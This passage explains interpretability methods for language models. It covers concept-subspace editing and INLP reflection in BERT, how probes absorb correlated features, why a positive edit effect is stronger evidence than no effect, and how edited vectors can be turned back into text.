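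Their objection applies to reflection as well. But separate influences are also an assumption, and not clearly a better one. *Boy* and *boys* share most of their meaning, so if one has an unusual hidden state, the other may too. For subject number, a researcher could check by running BERT on both sentences and comparing the real plural hidden state with each edit's result. The clause boundary has no matching sentence to compare against, because moving the gap in the skater sentence inside the relative clause would change the sentence's structure. Lemberger and Saillenfest see this as an advantage of editing vectors, which works even where nobody could write the corresponding text.

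Edited vectors only partly match the vectors of real counterfactual texts, where such texts exist. One test used 40,000 synthetic sentences about people's moods, along with versions that changed the person's gender or race. For gender, a mood classifier gave the same prediction for the edited vector and the real counterfactual in 83% of cases, but in 72% when its training data linked gender to mood. When people rewrote restaurant reviews to change the food from bad to good, the predicted rating rose by 1.83 stars, while editing the vectors raised it by 2.15. For service, the increases were 1.36 and 2.02 stars.

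### How a probe absorbs other concepts

Any method that uses a probe's direction can also change features that correlate with the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even if some coordinates identify the concept perfectly. A probe trained to find the widest gap between two groups will also use another feature if that feature separates the examples closest to the boundary.

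Suppose the first coordinate encodes the clause boundary and the second encodes something else. Two "inside" hidden states are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two "outside" ones are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate separates the groups, with the nearest points 1 unit from the decision boundary. The second coordinate averages zero in both groups, so it has no overall correlation with the label. But its sign matches the label for the two points nearest that boundary, and an SVM can increase the distance to 1.41 by using the direction (1, 1).

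Reflecting (3, −1) along that direction gives (1, −3). The probe now predicts "outside", as the correctness proof guarantees. But the first coordinate is still positive, which means "inside", and the unrelated feature has changed from −1 to −3. A second INLP round would add the remaining direction, and reflecting along both directions would then flip the signs of both coordinates, including the unrelated one.

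Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments on four datasets. The more closely a concept correlated with the classifier's main task, the more task information INLP removed, until the classifier could only guess. They argue that this makes amnesic probing unreliable, because accuracy can fall even if the network never used the deleted concept. In the comments on *A mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, Ravfogel defends the methods as "effective in practice" and cites *Amnesic Probing* for ways to test their robustness. The two positions are compatible, since the proof shows that a probe can absorb another feature but doesn't show how much this affects a particular BERT experiment.

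Researchers can reduce the problem by balancing the training data, as the relative-clause study did with its choice of words and verb tense. But they can only balance features they have thought of. Equal averages may not be enough, as the four points show, because the examples near the boundary have the most influence on an SVM. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that the many dimensions of hidden states make spurious correlations a considerable risk.

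A researcher can check directly whether the edit also changes another property, called a bystander concept, as Canby and colleagues did with the number of a second noun. A control using random subspaces tests for general damage but does little to rule out a correlated feature, since a random direction is unlikely to align with that feature.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls a related difficulty the "Rashomon effect". If changing either of two properties has the same effect on the output, the experiment can't establish which one the network uses. Test sentences for which the two properties predict different outputs can distinguish them. In the relative-clause study, a feature such as position in the sentence may have influenced the probes, but it could explain the results only if it also affected which noun the verb agrees with.

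### Why a predicted effect is stronger evidence than no effect

Suppose an edit has the predicted effect in 60% of experiments on networks that use the concept and in 5% of experiments on networks that don't. Finding the effect then multiplies the odds that the network uses the concept by 12 (60/5), while finding no effect divides those odds by only about 2.4 (95/40). These figures are invented, but a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one whenever an edit often fails on networks that use the concept and rarely produces the predicted effect on networks that don't.

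An edit can fail to change the information the network uses if the network encodes the concept nonlinearly, or if the researcher learned the directions at the wrong position, as Hao and Linzen initially did for BERT's last layers. It can also fail if the network holds the information in more than one place. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One layer has three units that hold i + j, i + j + k and k, but only the unit that holds i + j + k affects the output.

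For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit from 3 to −3 leaves the output at 6. The network still uses i and j, since both contribute to the middle unit, so the unchanged output doesn't show that it ignores them. A probe could also read i + j by subtracting the last unit from the middle one, and reflecting along that direction would change the output to 3. Whether the edit changes the output therefore depends on which of two equally accurate probes the researcher trains.

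*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Probes that used the full hidden state were at least 99.9% accurate in both. An edit along one direction worked in Chameleon-7B, but in BAGEL, edits along one or several directions didn't have the selective effect the researchers wanted. The BAGEL result rules out a simple way to control the model along those directions, but the model may still use the information in other ways.

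Reflection can also produce the predicted effect by accident. A unit in a later layer might favour *are* only when the number coordinate is below −5. If real coordinates stay between −4 and 4, the unit is never active on real inputs. Reflection at α = 4 would change a singular subject's coordinate from 3 to −12, activating the unit and producing the predicted plural verb. The network would then appear to use a coordinate that it does not normally use. An exact mirror image is less likely to cause this but still can, since a unit could also respond to an unusual combination of coordinates such as (−3, 1).

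An accident of this kind is less likely to produce a whole pattern of results. The imagined unit would make singular subjects take plural verbs but would have no effect after plural subjects, whose coordinates move from −3 to 12. Reversing those verbs too would require another unused unit with the opposite preference. Hao and Linzen's accuracy of 15.4% requires reversals in both directions, so it is hard to explain by accident.

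The clause-boundary results are weaker but also specific. The "inside" edit should favour *are* when the attractor is plural and *is* when it is singular, so a unit that always favours the same verb could not explain increased errors in both cases. General damage could still explain them, but this is less likely.

To check whether the unusual vectors produced by reflection caused the predicted effect, a researcher could repeat the experiment with the same concept subspace but a more natural edit, such as a shift between the group averages or Guerner and colleagues' replacement. If the effect persists, the unusual vectors are probably not the cause. If it disappears, the result is ambiguous, because the more natural edit may be too weak.

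### Turning an edited vector back into text

Another way to find out what an edit changed is to convert the edited vector into text. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, later titled *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, do this for vectors that represent short biographies. They encode a biography s, apply an edit f, and use a trained inverter to find text that matches the result:

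s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s)))

The inverter is a pair of language models. The first generates an initial guess at the text from the edited vector. The second compares the guess's vector with the edited one and revises the text, repeating this until the two vectors are close enough.

One original biography describes a Florida lawyer called Barry Wax. After Singh and colleagues' covariance-matching edit from male to female, the text refers to "Ms. Wax" and adds practice areas including family law and bankruptcy. The text from a stronger version of the edit mentions child custody. Changes like these can reveal what else a network associates with gender, but some may come from the inverter. Even the version with gender deleted rearranges the biography and begins a list of practice areas that the original does not contain.

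Avitan and colleagues therefore also reconstructed biographies from unedited vectors. Average perplexity under Mistral 7B was 22.6 for the originals, 18.2 for the unedited reconstructions and 18.3 after the covariance-matching edit. So inversion made the text more predictable, and the edit barely changed that. Readers thought 86% of the edited men's biographies were about women, up from 10% before the edit. For women's biographies, the share thought to be about men rose from 3% to 82%, although readers found those edited texts less readable than the originals.

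When the researchers removed gender from women's biographies with LEACE, the share that people perceived as male rose from 11% to 66%, so deletion did not produce neutral text. The inverter apparently tended to write about a man when the vector did not clearly indicate gender.

Fluent text is weak evidence that an edited vector is natural. The inverter was trained on real biographies, so it may turn even a strange vector into ordinary prose. The experiments did not test reflection, and they used one vector for a whole passage. AlterRep edits the hidden state of a single token in the middle of the network, so applying the method to it would require a different inverter.

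For models that generate text, Ravfogel and colleagues avoid the inverter by reusing the original text's random draws. A language model can choose each word by adding random noise to every word's score and picking the word with the highest total. Their algorithm samples noise values that could have produced the original text, then runs the edited model with those values.

Suppose the scores are 2 for *is* and 1 for *are*, and the sampled noise is 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the model writes *is*. If an edit swaps the scores and the noise stays the same, the totals become 1.3 and 2.9, and the model writes *are*. An edit that left every score unchanged would reproduce the original text, so any difference comes from the edit. The comparison can show unintended changes in wording, but not whether they come from the intended concept or from another feature in the same subspace.
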